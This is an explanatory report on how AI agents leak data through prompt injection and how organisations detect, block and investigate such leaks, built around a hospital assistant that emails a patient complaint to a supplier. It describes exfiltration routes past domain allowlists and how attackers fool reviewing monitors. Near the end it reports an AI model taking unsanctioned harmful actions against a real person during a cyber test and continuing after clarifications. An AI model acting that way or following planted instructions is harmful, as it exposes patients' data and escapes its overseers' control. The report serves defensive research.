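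When a language model reviewed alerts in Canale's tests, it dismissed 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. It dismissed more attacks when the attackers wrote an innocent explanation into a field they controlled. The final design therefore sent the highest-risk alerts straight to people. The hospital should do the same with any alert that involves the supplier's message, because the reviewing model would have to read that message too.

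### What tests on agent activity have found

The best evidence from real traffic comes from a system Li and colleagues describe at Uber, which monitored coding agents on more than 7,200 computers and processed over 10,000 sessions a day. One model screens every session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones using the tools' source code, known attack methods and company policy. Analysts judged that 34% of the alerts were real problems, 17% were real but harmless activity (mostly by Uber's own security testers), and 49% were false.

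Half the alerts could be real without contradicting the base-rate calculation because Uber's main problem was not rare. Staff and agents had exposed hundreds of passwords and keys outside the company, and these exposures made up most of the real alerts. Nobody knows how many other leaks the system missed, so its detection rate is unknown.

Uber later added a filter that uses patterns and a measure of randomness to detect credentials and block them before a prompt reaches the agent. In hundreds of thousands of sessions, it correctly identified 206 credentials and wrongly flagged six other strings. That is at most about three false alarms per 100,000 sessions, close to the rate the calculation requires. However, the filter was detecting data with a fixed format, which a paraphrased complaint does not have.

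*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) describes a model trained mainly on attacks and tested on 30 hand-labelled traces. The model labelled ten of the 15 harmless traces malicious and the other five suspicious. In one of the ten, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model described this as data exfiltration.

| Test | Normal activity | Was it real? | Attacks caught | Normal activity flagged |
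|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Uber | Over 10,000 sessions a day | Yes | Unknown | Rate not given; 49% of alerts false |
| Li and colleagues, own benchmark | 260 tasks | No, but partly modelled on Uber's | 28 of 42 (67%) | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo | 55 tasks | No | 38 of 38 | 3 (5.5%) |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 605 sessions | No, benchmark tasks | 93% | 7% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 502 sessions | No, benchmark tasks | 61% | 21% |
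| Leong, order of tool calls | 4,160 sessions | No | 98% | 24.7% to 57.6% |
| Del Rosario | 15 traces | Described as real | 9 of 15 (60%) | 10 (67%) |

Zavrak tested several classifiers, and the rows give the one with the highest area under the curve on each data set.

The zero in the second row comes from only 260 normal tasks. When a detector makes no errors on *n* normal cases, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 260 tasks that is 1.2%, or about 12,000 false alarms in a million normal sessions. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 normal sessions with no false alarms. Uber has that many sessions in a month, but the benchmarks all have far fewer.

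Where the normal examples come from also affects the results. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that a detector wrongly flagged 19.9% of harmless records in their original form, but only 3.2% of those that came in a wrapper. Zavrak found that the metadata-only classifier's area under the curve rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, because it had learned to recognise the tasks. The attacks in that data all targeted a single model, so even the better classifier may have learned something about that model's style.

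*TraceAegis* (2025) is closer to the hospital's situation because its test included an agent that sorts patients by urgency. The system learns the stable sequences in an agent's normal work and checks whether new sessions meet the conditions of those sequences. It scored higher overall than general language models on the same task. According to Zavrak, its F1 score was above 0.94, but it needs labelled templates for each scenario. The system therefore suits an agent with a fixed procedure better than an assistant that answers whatever arrives in the mail.

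### Planted credentials and signals inside the model

A canary is a fake item that no legitimate task needs, so its appearance in outgoing text has few innocent explanations. This makes canaries one of the few signals that can meet the false positive rate the calculation demands. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, placed fake credentials in a model's context and watched for them in its output. If an attacker picks one credential at random from *m* real ones and *k* fakes, the chance of detection is

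*P* = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the chance that the detector misses a fake it should have caught. With one real credential, nine fakes and a 1% miss rate, *P* is 0.9 × 0.99 = 89%. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot tell which credential is real. In a test on public sets of attack prompts, a search for canaries in the output caught 30% of attacks, with no false alarms on harmless prompts.

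The hospital could plant a fake pump complaint containing an invented name and watch for that name in outgoing mail. This would not have caught the summary, which came from a real complaint. An alert whenever the assistant opened the fake file would work even if the assistant reworded the contents, but a legitimate search for pump complaints would also trigger it.

Chauhan and Revankar also examined the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They built a baseline from 500 harmless prompts and measured how far a new prompt's states departed from it before the model wrote anything. On prompts kept out of training, the area under the curve was 0.998 and the false positive rate was 1.5%. The method worked even when the attacker asked for the credential in encoded form, which defeats many text filters.

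A false positive rate of 1.5% would produce 15,000 false alarms in a million sessions. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models do not have. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) suggests that a detector of this kind may partly be responding to the type of conversation it saw in training.

The combined methods caught 94% of attacks, with a 1.8% false positive rate. The system raised an alarm if any component did, so it caught more attacks than any single component but also raised more false alarms. The system did not cover credentials sent through tool calls, which the paper calls a severe blind spot. The hospital's assistant leaked the complaint through a tool call.

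### Adding up leakage over a conversation

An attacker can extract a secret a little at a time, so that no single answer looks dangerous. Chauhan and Revankar addressed this by estimating how much each answer reveals about the secret and adding up the estimates:

total after turn *T* = *Î*₁ + *Î*₂ + … + *Î*_T

Here *Î* is the estimate for one turn, in bits. A trained model produces it by comparing how well the answer fits the real secret with how well it fits 16 decoys. The system blocks further answers once the total reaches a set budget, ten bits in the main test.

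The researchers wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns. Each conversation included four to eight attempts to extract part of a credential. The running total detected 90% of the conversations, on average at the ninth turn, with no false blocks. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%. The benchmark is small and synthetic, and the researchers made it themselves, so the results are better evidence for keeping a running total than for the exact percentages.

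The method works only on slow leaks. Each turn can add at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits, so the total cannot reach the ten-bit limit before the third turn, even if the model reveals the whole credential in the first. Some conversations went undetected because the attacks came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new session. The estimate can be lower than the amount that leaked, so a low total does not prove that a secret is safe.

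A running total for each outside recipient might be more useful to the hospital than one for each conversation. If the supplier asked one yes-or-no question a week about different complaints, no single session would look unusual. A total across sessions could reveal the pattern, but the hospital would have to estimate what each answer disclosed about the complaints, which was not done in the published test.

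### Slow leaks, changing agents and new ones

Ordinary monitoring can miss slow leaks because it soon drops or discounts past events. Google Cloud's *Match section syntax* limits a detection rule's time window to 48 hours, so a single rule cannot count weekly events. Canale's risk scores lose half their value every six hours. If one signal of weight 0.4 arrives each day, the score settles at about 0.42 and never reaches the alert level of 0.7. Tracking events for longer would help with slow leaks, but legitimate exchanges with a regular supplier would also accumulate.

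Baselines become outdated when the agent changes. Leong tested models from different companies on the same harmless tasks and found that some never looked up a fact before sending mail, while others did so in 76% to 100% of sessions. A routine model upgrade could multiply false alarms. How an agent searches also affects how often it looks facts up. GPT-4.1 never looked anything up first when it had to request a fact by its exact name, but did so in 82.5% of sessions when it could search by meaning.

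A detector can miss a leak when an agent switches tools, even if its behaviour is otherwise the same. When Leong's agents leaked data by sharing a document instead of sending an email, the detector caught none of 37 successful attacks. It caught all 37 after Leong told it to treat the new tool like email. A detector can also miss leaks when a framework retrieves stored text for the agent without a logged tool call. In one comparison, the detector caught all 39 attacks with logged retrieval and none of 57 without it. Logging the framework's own retrieval would close that gap.

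The team at Uber keeps its detector's prompts at fixed versions and reruns its benchmark tests before changing a model or prompt. The hospital should also record the assistant's model version with every session. In one of Leong's tests, the share of harmless sessions flagged changed by a factor of about 44 between two dates. Leong traced this to a change in how often the agents completed their tasks, but could not establish why that had changed, because neither set of records included the model version. The hospital needs a new baseline whenever the assistant changes. At 2,000 sessions a day, a strict threshold requires 50 days of data, and the next upgrade may come before the hospital has collected it.

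A new agent has no history. Labelled examples from similar agents help, but Zavrak's results suggest that a few are not enough. On the main benchmark, a classifier's area under the curve was 0.58 with 1% of the labels, 0.80 with 10% and 0.94 with all of them. If a team instead treats an agent's first weeks as normal, it may build a leak into the baseline. The hospital could have staff read every outside email from a new assistant during those weeks and use canaries, which need no history, from the first day.

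## Can limits on where data may flow replace recognition of the data?

Content rules are meant to recognise a leak by its wording, and behavioural baselines by how unusual it is. An organisation can instead decide in advance which data may go to whom, and track where each piece of data came from. The hospital's summary contained nothing a content detector could match, but software could have established, regardless of the wording, that the summary drew on a complaint file and that its recipient was a supplier.

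### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate externally. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that nobody can yet reliably prevent such theft while an agent has all three. He is unimpressed by filters that catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

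The hospital's assistant had all three capabilities. Removing any one of them would have stopped the leak, at different costs.

| Capability removed | How the hospital could remove it | Effect on the leak | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Bar the purchasing assistant from the complaints store | The search finds no complaint | Purchasing staff cannot use it on complaints |
| Untrusted text | Keep outside mail away from the assistant | The planted instruction never reaches the model | The assistant cannot answer suppliers |
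| A way out | Let the assistant write drafts but not send them | The summary stays in the drafts folder | A clerk has to read and send every reply |

Drafts help only if the clerk reads them. Data can also leave by routes other than email, as the image request in EchoLeak showed. Keeping outside mail away from the assistant would not stop it from disclosing too much to a colleague when no attacker is involved.

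Willison considers the route by which data leaves the easiest of the three to restrict. OpenAI restricts it with Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. According to the OpenAI help page that Willison quotes, the mode limits outgoing network requests but does not keep planted instructions from reaching the model. OpenAI's security chief recommends it for people at elevated risk, because it reduces functionality. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against someone determined to steal data.

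### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control lets an agent keep all three capabilities and blocks only the tool calls that would send particular data to the wrong place. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how this works for agents:

1. When the agent reads something, software attaches two labels to it. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted.
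2. Whatever the model writes gets the strictest combination of the labels on everything in its context.
3. Before each tool call, software outside the model compares the labels with a policy and allows or blocks the call.

If the model writes a text *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

readers(*y*) = readers(*x*₁) ∩ readers(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ)

where ∩ keeps only the people who appear on every list. The text is trusted only if every input is trusted. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send *y* to a set of recipients *D* only if

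*D* ⊆ readers(*y*)

which means that every recipient must be on the list. An integrity rule adds that a consequential tool call may go ahead only if it rests entirely on trusted text.

In the hospital case, the labels might be as follows.

| Text in context | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Supplier's message | Purchasing staff, the supplier | Untrusted |
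| Complaint file | Complaints team, purchasing staff | Trusted |
| Assistant's summary | Purchasing staff | Untrusted |

The supplier is not among the summary's permitted readers, so the software blocks the email. It would also block a one-word "Yes", and a "No" if an empty search result carried the same label. The complaint had no sensitivity label, but the software would not need one if it took the list of readers from the file's access permissions.

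The confidentiality rule is useful even without an attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails can be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could have replied on its own.

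The integrity rule interferes with more ordinary work than the confidentiality rule does. For example, a reply to a supplier about a late delivery draws on the supplier's message and a delivery schedule that the supplier may see, so it passes the confidentiality rule. But it fails the integrity rule because all supplier messages are untrusted. Costa and colleagues note that the confidentiality rule alone does not stop a planted instruction from steering the agent, but it limits what the instruction can disclose.

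Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages is a compromise that allows a message if the context is trusted or if every recipient may already read the content, and otherwise asks the user. This would let the delivery reply through and hold the complaint summary. But it would also allow any disclosure in a trusted context, including one the assistant made because it misjudged what the supplier needed. For patients' files, the hospital would do better to apply the confidentiality rule in every context.

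### CaMeL and FIDES

Once an agent reads a single outside email, its context stays untrusted. Two systems published in 2025 reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design of Google DeepMind's CaMeL. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads the emails and documents but cannot call tools. Willison had proposed this division in 2023, but the DeepMind researchers found a gap in it. If the quarantined model extracts an address from a message, an attacker can make it return a different address, and the planned email goes there. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which tracks where each value came from. The interpreter blocks an email to an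 address taken from an untrusted message unless the address is already trusted or the user approves it.

The supplier's message could not have added a complaint search to such a program, because the program would have existed before any model read the message. But a request like "Answer this morning's supplier mail" is hard to turn into a program before a model has read the mail.

FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides a tool's result only when showing it would make the context's label stricter. The planning model then gets a variable name in place of the text. It can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer has little room for a planted instruction, so a policy may accept one from an untrusted source. The hospital could relax its integrity rule for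 such answers but not its confidentiality rule, because even a single "yes" about a complaint would leak information.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates tasks in office work, travel, chat and banking. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks to compare it with their own agent, Randori. The table gives the tasks completed without an attack and the attacks that succeeded with policy checks on.

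| System | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o, all four groups | 61% | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2, banking | 67% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5, banking | 71% | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2, banking | Always on | 75% | 2 of 432 |

The FIDES percentages are averages of the four groups. The benchmark counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspecting them, for example because the policy permitted the action. They also report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of restrictions. A basic agent with no restrictions completed 84%, so protection lowered completion by about 34 percentage points. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the restricted agent doubled to 16 points.

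The labels in the FIDES test were better than a hospital's would be, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result of zero is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but the test did not measure how often an organisation would get them right.

Most of CaMeL's protection came from planning each task before reading untrusted data. With the policy checks off, it still resisted the attack in 617 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in the program for that task. In this test, the checks stopped the last 1% of attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The checks might be more valuable against attacks designed specifically for CaMeL.

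*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that, on newly generated attacks, CaMeL with GPT-4o mini let 5% succeed and completed 32.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a defence based on detection, let 12.5% succeed and completed 75%. An organisation that can tolerate some successful attacks might reasonably prefer detection, but a hospital that sends patient data probably should not.

### Newer systems and the first products

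Randori avoids much of CaMeL's loss in task completion by letting its program declare in advance that it will accept certain untrusted data. Without that option, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. The tests used only 16 different tasks, so all these percentages are rough. Across three models, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Flow control cannot help much there, because the user told the agent to follow the file's instructions.

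Garby and colleagues also gave machine-checked proofs that programs in their language keep their labels. CaMeL has no such proof, and they found leaks in it. For example, a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. FIDES's guarantee excludes this kind of leak by design. In the hospital, the supplier might infer that a complaint exists from whether the assistant replies, even if the reply contains nothing confidential.

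*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to several agents working together. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about sequences of tool calls, since a CaMeL policy checks each call separately.

FIDES has reached products only as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May for Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support, and GitHub's server can label material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as private.

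Developers still have to label their data sources. According to the May announcement, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, while Microsoft's documentation gives the default for a tool's output as untrusted and public. The documentation describes its default as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. If the hospital forgot to label its complaints store, the software would treat the complaints as public. The mail tool has to accept untrusted contexts to answer suppliers, so it would send the summary.

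### When labels spread and people approve everything

Labels only get stricter as an agent works. After an assistant has read one complaint, everything it writes in that session carries the complaint's restrictions, even a reply about delivery dates. Starting a new session for each supplier would help, and so would hiding the complaint in a variable until the assistant needs it.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) removes labels from inputs that the model did not use. Its tool examines the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output, and learns from annotated examples which inputs mattered. In an agent with information-flow control, it removed about half of the needless labels and let no attack through. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that did matter, it removed 44% to 66% of the needless labels, depending on the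 model.

The gain is small because only 12% to 14% of inputs in the software studied went unused, so removing half of those labels would free about one input in 15. Each of the 1% of misses also removes a restriction that the output should have had. The check before the tool call is still exact, but it now relies on estimated labels.

When a label is too strict, the usual remedy is to ask a person for approval, but people approve too much. Willison describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Each session included one request for permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. A clerk who approves supplier mail all day may be no more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

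Microsoft replies that labels allow fewer, more informative requests that can name the people who would gain access and show where the untrusted text came from. Neither Microsoft account gives evidence that people refuse more often when they see these details.

Anthropic proposes automatic checks instead, and reports that its own checks would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It also commissioned a test in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against its newer models with those checks on. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so other kinds of attack might still succeed. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that such checks could recognise a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

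### Approved destinations can pass data on

A list of approved destinations is simpler than labels, and it restricts where data can go without examining the data. Its weakness is that a domain is not a recipient. EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft address that forwarded requests, and Willison has collected cases that failed in other ways:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only listed domains, which included Anthropic's own. Researchers had the agent upload files there using an attacker's account, from which the attacker could retrieve them.
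- Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed by default a site on which anyone can create a page that records incoming requests.
- Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers registered it and received the data.

A stricter rule can also fail. Claude's chat service let the model open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages the model had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got the model to spell out the user's name by following the links. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

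These failures are reasons to list accounts and exact addresses instead of whole domains, and to review the list regularly. A list is still useful, because each attacker had to find a way around it. But even a perfect list would have allowed the hospital's email, because the supplier was a regular contact.

### Testing whether a permitted recipient gets too much

Suppose the hospital does want the supplier to know about a faulty pump. The clerk asks the assistant to send the serial number and the date of the fault from the complaint file. A rule that covers the whole file must either block the email or, once the clerk approves it, allow everything in the email. Labeling each field would solve this where the fields are separate, but not where the details are mixed together in a paragraph.

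Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, test agents for this kind of over-sharing before deployment. They define the excess as

*D*(excess) = (*D*(sent) \ (*D*(needed) ∪ *D*(intended))) ∩ *D*(retrieved)

where the backslash means "except for". If the assistant sends the serial number, the date, the pump's model and the patient's age, and the supplier needs the model to identify the pump, the excess is the patient's age.

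AgentRaft maps which of an agent's tools can pass data to which others and finds every path from a tool that reads data to one that sends it out. For each path, it writes realistic requests that state exactly which details to share. It then runs the agent, records what it sends, and has three language models vote on whether each extra detail was necessary. On four test agents, it flagged 319 of 474 paths, and human reviewers confirmed 295 of them (92.5%).

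The researchers also tested Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes, all running on the same language model. The agents over-shared on 759 of 2,337 paths (32.5%). In the runs with over-sharing, about 80% of the details they sent were unnecessary. The rate per request ranged from 12% for Claude Code to 34% for Codex, so the software around the model makes a large difference. These products may over-share at different rates with their usual models.

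A path counted as affected if at least one of five requests caused over-sharing, and the personal data was synthetic. The paper gives no overall detection rate, only that 150 requests found 75 of 76 known problems, all 76 of which AgentRaft itself had found. The hospital could use such a test to decide which tools to narrow before staff start using an assistant, but the test would not stop an email as it was being sent.

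### Comparison with narrow permissions

Least privilege, the old principle of giving a program only the access its task requires, needs no new technology. Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent's access should be decided at each tool call, because broad access granted at the start of a session covers actions nobody anticipated. The table compares the main options on the hospital's leak and on an ordinary reply about a late delivery.

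| Measure | Complaint summary | Delivery reply | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved recipients | Allowed | Allowed | Anything sent to a regular contact |
| No access to complaints for purchasing | Impossible | Allowed | Excess data from files the assistant still needs |
| Confidentiality rule | Blocked or held | Allowed | Data with wrong labels; exceptions approved by habit |
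| Integrity rule | Blocked or held | Blocked or held | Over-sharing when no outside text is involved |

Narrow permissions are the most practical defense against this leak, because a purchasing assistant rarely needs patients' complaints and losing access to them would barely affect its work. The confidentiality rule is more useful for an assistant that has to work with both complaints and suppliers, such as one that serves the team investigating faulty equipment. Microsoft's software can run with enforcement off, so the hospital could first count how many ordinary replies the rule would have stopped.

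None of these measures limits what a recipient can piece together from many permitted messages, which Surapani and colleagues list among the main unsolved problems. They also don't separate the details in a file that the supplier may see from those it may not. For such files, the hospital still needs something that recognises the data, such as a pattern rule for record numbers or a person who reads the email before it is sent.

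## How is a leak investigated when the harmful step was a model's decision?

In an ordinary intrusion, an investigator looks for something abnormal that got in, such as a malformed web request or a malicious attachment. Finding it usually explains most of what followed. The hospital's leak has no such item because every step was valid. The investigator instead has to explain why the model searched for a complaint and sent a summary of it, when it might have done neither on another run.

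*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) similarly contrasts attacks on agents with conventional exploits, which investigators usually trace to a faulty line of code. In the agent attacks it covers, the code around the model did what its developers wrote it to do, and the malicious text arrived through a legitimate function call. The fault was that nothing checked text from outside.

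### Preserving the evidence

When the supplier calls on the morning of 4 March, a day after the email, some of the evidence may already be gone. The retrieval trace shows that the search index was built at 02:00 on 3 March. If the hospital rebuilds the index every night, a newer index had replaced it hours before the call.

The hospital should first withdraw the assistant's permission to send outside mail. Resetting the assistant would also stop the mail, but could erase the memory that investigators need. Staff then copy the evidence, hash the copies and suspend automatic deletion.

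| Evidence | Why it may disappear |
|---|---|
| Records and stored text of session 412, with the table that links labels to records | Retention limits; a partial export may omit the table |
| Supplier's message 2207 | The clerk may delete it |
| Complaint file 931, version 2 | The complaints team is still editing the file |
| The email that the assistant sent | Mailbox clean-up |
| The assistant's memory | The software merges and rewrites notes |
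| The AI provider's records of the requests | The provider's own retention limit |

Investigators should preserve the supplier's message in its original form, because a printout would not show white text on a white background. They should also avoid giving it to another AI assistant that has tools. If the message contains a planted instruction, that assistant might follow it too.

### Fixing the versions and rebuilding the timeline

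The investigator next records the exact versions of the model, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the search settings and the mail rule, which together shaped the model's decision. The model's public name may not identify the version, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. If the provider has since retired the version that sent the email, any later test will have to use a different model.

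The retrieval trace gives the order of events within the session. The investigator adds what other systems recorded, such as when the supplier's message arrived and when somebody last changed the assistant's access. The systems' clocks may differ, and if the mail server's clock were a minute slow, the email would appear to precede the search. Event numbers and message IDs are therefore safer than timestamps for establishing the order. A missing log entry doesn't prove that the assistant never read a file, since Copilot's audit log omitted some of the files Copilot had read in 2025.

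The investigator works backwards from the email to find the text that entered first. The trace points to the supplier's message, but planted text could also have arrived weeks earlier and stayed in the assistant's memory as a note. So the investigator has to trace every item in the context to its source, including notes that look like the hospital's own.

### Origin: connecting an agent's log to its code

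Tracing text back to its source is difficult when the log records an agent's work only in broad steps, such as planning a search or opening a web page. Each step involves many function calls, which the log rarely records. Cai, Kim and Liu built a tool called Origin to link the steps to the function calls. It looks for the compromise entry point, the function call that first returned the malicious content.

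The main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that researches a question and writes a report. A user complains that one report contains false information. The log lists the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the model. From these, an analyst can rule out a model error and manipulated web pages. The remaining explanation is a poisoned document in the application's knowledge base, but the code contains 1,895 function calls that could have brought in untrusted content. Using the log to discard irrelevant parts of the program removes only 20% of these calls, leaving 1,518. Checking them by hand would take hours.

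Origin represents the program as a graph with two layers. The lower layer contains the program's variables, with an edge wherever data can pass from one to another. The upper layer contains its functions, which Origin sorts into regions by what they do:

- receiving input
- planning and acting
- recalling stored information
- assembling prompts

Functions that fit none of these go into a region for unknowns. Other edges connect each function to the variables it uses. To sort the functions, Origin relies on developers to label those that read or write an information source. These made up 2.4% to 8.9% of the functions in the applications tested. Fixed rules then spread the labels along the paths that data can take.

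An analyst might first query the graph to find which stored information can reach a prompt and where the prompt can lead to an action. This query returns a small part of the graph, from which the analyst picks a likely start and end point. A second query returns the possible paths between them.

Cai, Kim and Liu tested Origin on eight incidents in five applications. It led to the correct entry point every time, with no other candidates left. Five incidents took two queries each, and the other three, which unfolded over separate sessions, took four each. The first query cut the variables to between 6% and 36% of the total. Three existing code-analysis tools succeeded only once in 24 attempts, even when the researchers gave them the correct start and end points, and the successful tool identified only part of the path.

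The test covered only eight incidents, and the researchers seem to have both staged the attacks and investigated them. Origin also misclassified some functions, with precision and recall between 70% and 88%. Its output is a line of code, not a document. If the application logged the inputs to the call on that line, the analyst can then find the poisoned file. Otherwise, the developers at least learn where to add a log entry before the next incident.

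Origin covers only applications whose code determines the order of the steps. It excludes agents that choose their own next step, such as the hospital's assistant, because one cannot tell from the code alone which tool the model would have called. One of the five applications contained a loop in which the model chose tools, but Origin still worked there because the malicious text entered before the loop and took effect after it. In the hospital, the assistant opened the supplier's message and sent the email within the same loop. The hospital therefore depends on records made while the assistant was running, especially the links from each passage to its source.

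### Testing whether the text caused the email

The supplier's message came before the email, but the assistant might have sent the summary anyway. To find out, the investigator can rebuild the context from just after the assistant opened the message and rerun the model from there. The rerun uses simulated tools that return the recorded search results and accept the email without sending it, because with the real mail tool, each rerun that reproduced the leak would send the complaint out again.

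The investigator then replaces only the suspicious passage with neutral text of similar length. Deleting the whole message would be a poor test, since the leak would stop if the assistant had nothing to answer. The investigator also does a set of runs with a harmless passage replaced instead, to check whether any edit would have had the same effect.

Each version needs many runs because a model's output usually involves random choices. Turning the randomness down doesn't always remove it on a provider's servers. The invented results below show what the hospital might find.

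| Supplier's message | Runs | Runs that emailed the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 18 (36%) |
| Suspicious passage replaced | 50 | 1 (2%) |
| Paragraph on delivery dates replaced | 50 | 17 (34%) |

The passage raised the leak rate by 34 percentage points. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 50 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 50) ≈ 0.14

so the true increase probably lies between 20 and 48 points. A method better suited to small counts gives 19 to 48, which is close enough.

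Five runs of each version would have been too few to show whether the passage made a difference. Suppose two of the five runs with the original message leaked and none of the other five did. If the passage had no effect, both leaks would still fall in the first group 22% of the time.

The hospital wants to know whether the passage caused one particular email, but the experiment measures only how often leaks occur. For every 36 leaks with the passage present, about 2 would be expected in the same number of runs without it, an excess of about 34. If the reruns match the original conditions, the hospital could reasonably conclude that the passage very probably caused the email. Sampling error weakens this conclusion somewhat. If the true leak rates were 24% with the passage and 10% without it, the unfavourable ends of their 95% ranges, the excess would be little more than half of the leaks with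 the passage present.

Even a strong result would not show that the supplier intended anything, since somebody else may have taken over the supplier's mail account.

### When several passages could be the cause

Replacing one passage at a time can miss the cause if two passages have the same effect. Suppose the supplier's request is also saved as a note in the assistant's memory. Replacing either copy alone might leave the leak rate unchanged, and the investigator would wrongly rule out both.

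Context attribution is meant to deal with many possible causes at once. The investigator divides the context into *n* parts, runs the model repeatedly with a random selection of parts removed, and fits a formula such as

score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* was present and 0 if not, *w*ᵢ estimates that part's influence, and *b* is the score with every part removed. Twenty parts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so the investigator tests only a sample. The score can be whether the model sent the email. The probability the model assigned to the recorded tool call is more informative, but not every provider reveals it.

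A plain sum cannot properly represent two passages that are each sufficient, so a large weight is a lead to check with a direct test, which in this example would remove both copies together. The score should also measure the model's action rather than its wording, because almost any removal changed the wording in the ProvenAI experiment. Customers of hosted models can rarely use attention-based methods such as Sightline.

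### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used replays to investigate an incident of its own. During a cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real person unconnected to the test, and wrote that this person was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that mistake explained the actions.

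The task had been too long for the model's context, so software had replaced the older text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step and inserted up to 16 clarifications, such as that the person was real and outside the test. They resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator without internet access answered every tool call, using information from the original records.

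| Summary | Runs in which Mythos 5 continued | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 | 86% to 100% |
| All 16, plus a section forbidding the action | 3 of 25 | 3% to 31% |

The ranges are calculated here from the published counts. They are far apart, so the added section clearly made a difference. However, it also told the model to undo its earlier actions, and the test does not separate the effects of the two instructions. The clarifications made no difference to whether the model continued, so correcting the factual error was not enough to stop it. Someone who read only the original record might have blamed the incident on that error.

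The starting point of a replay affects what it measures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 original runs. Those runs began at the start of the task, whereas the replays began when the model was already about to take a harmful step. The hospital would probably find a higher leak rate if it started its replays after the complaint search than if it started them from the clerk's request.

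The choice of model matters at least as much. In the same replays, a newer model, Opus 5.5, did not continue in any run, so an investigator with only that version would have failed to reproduce the incident.

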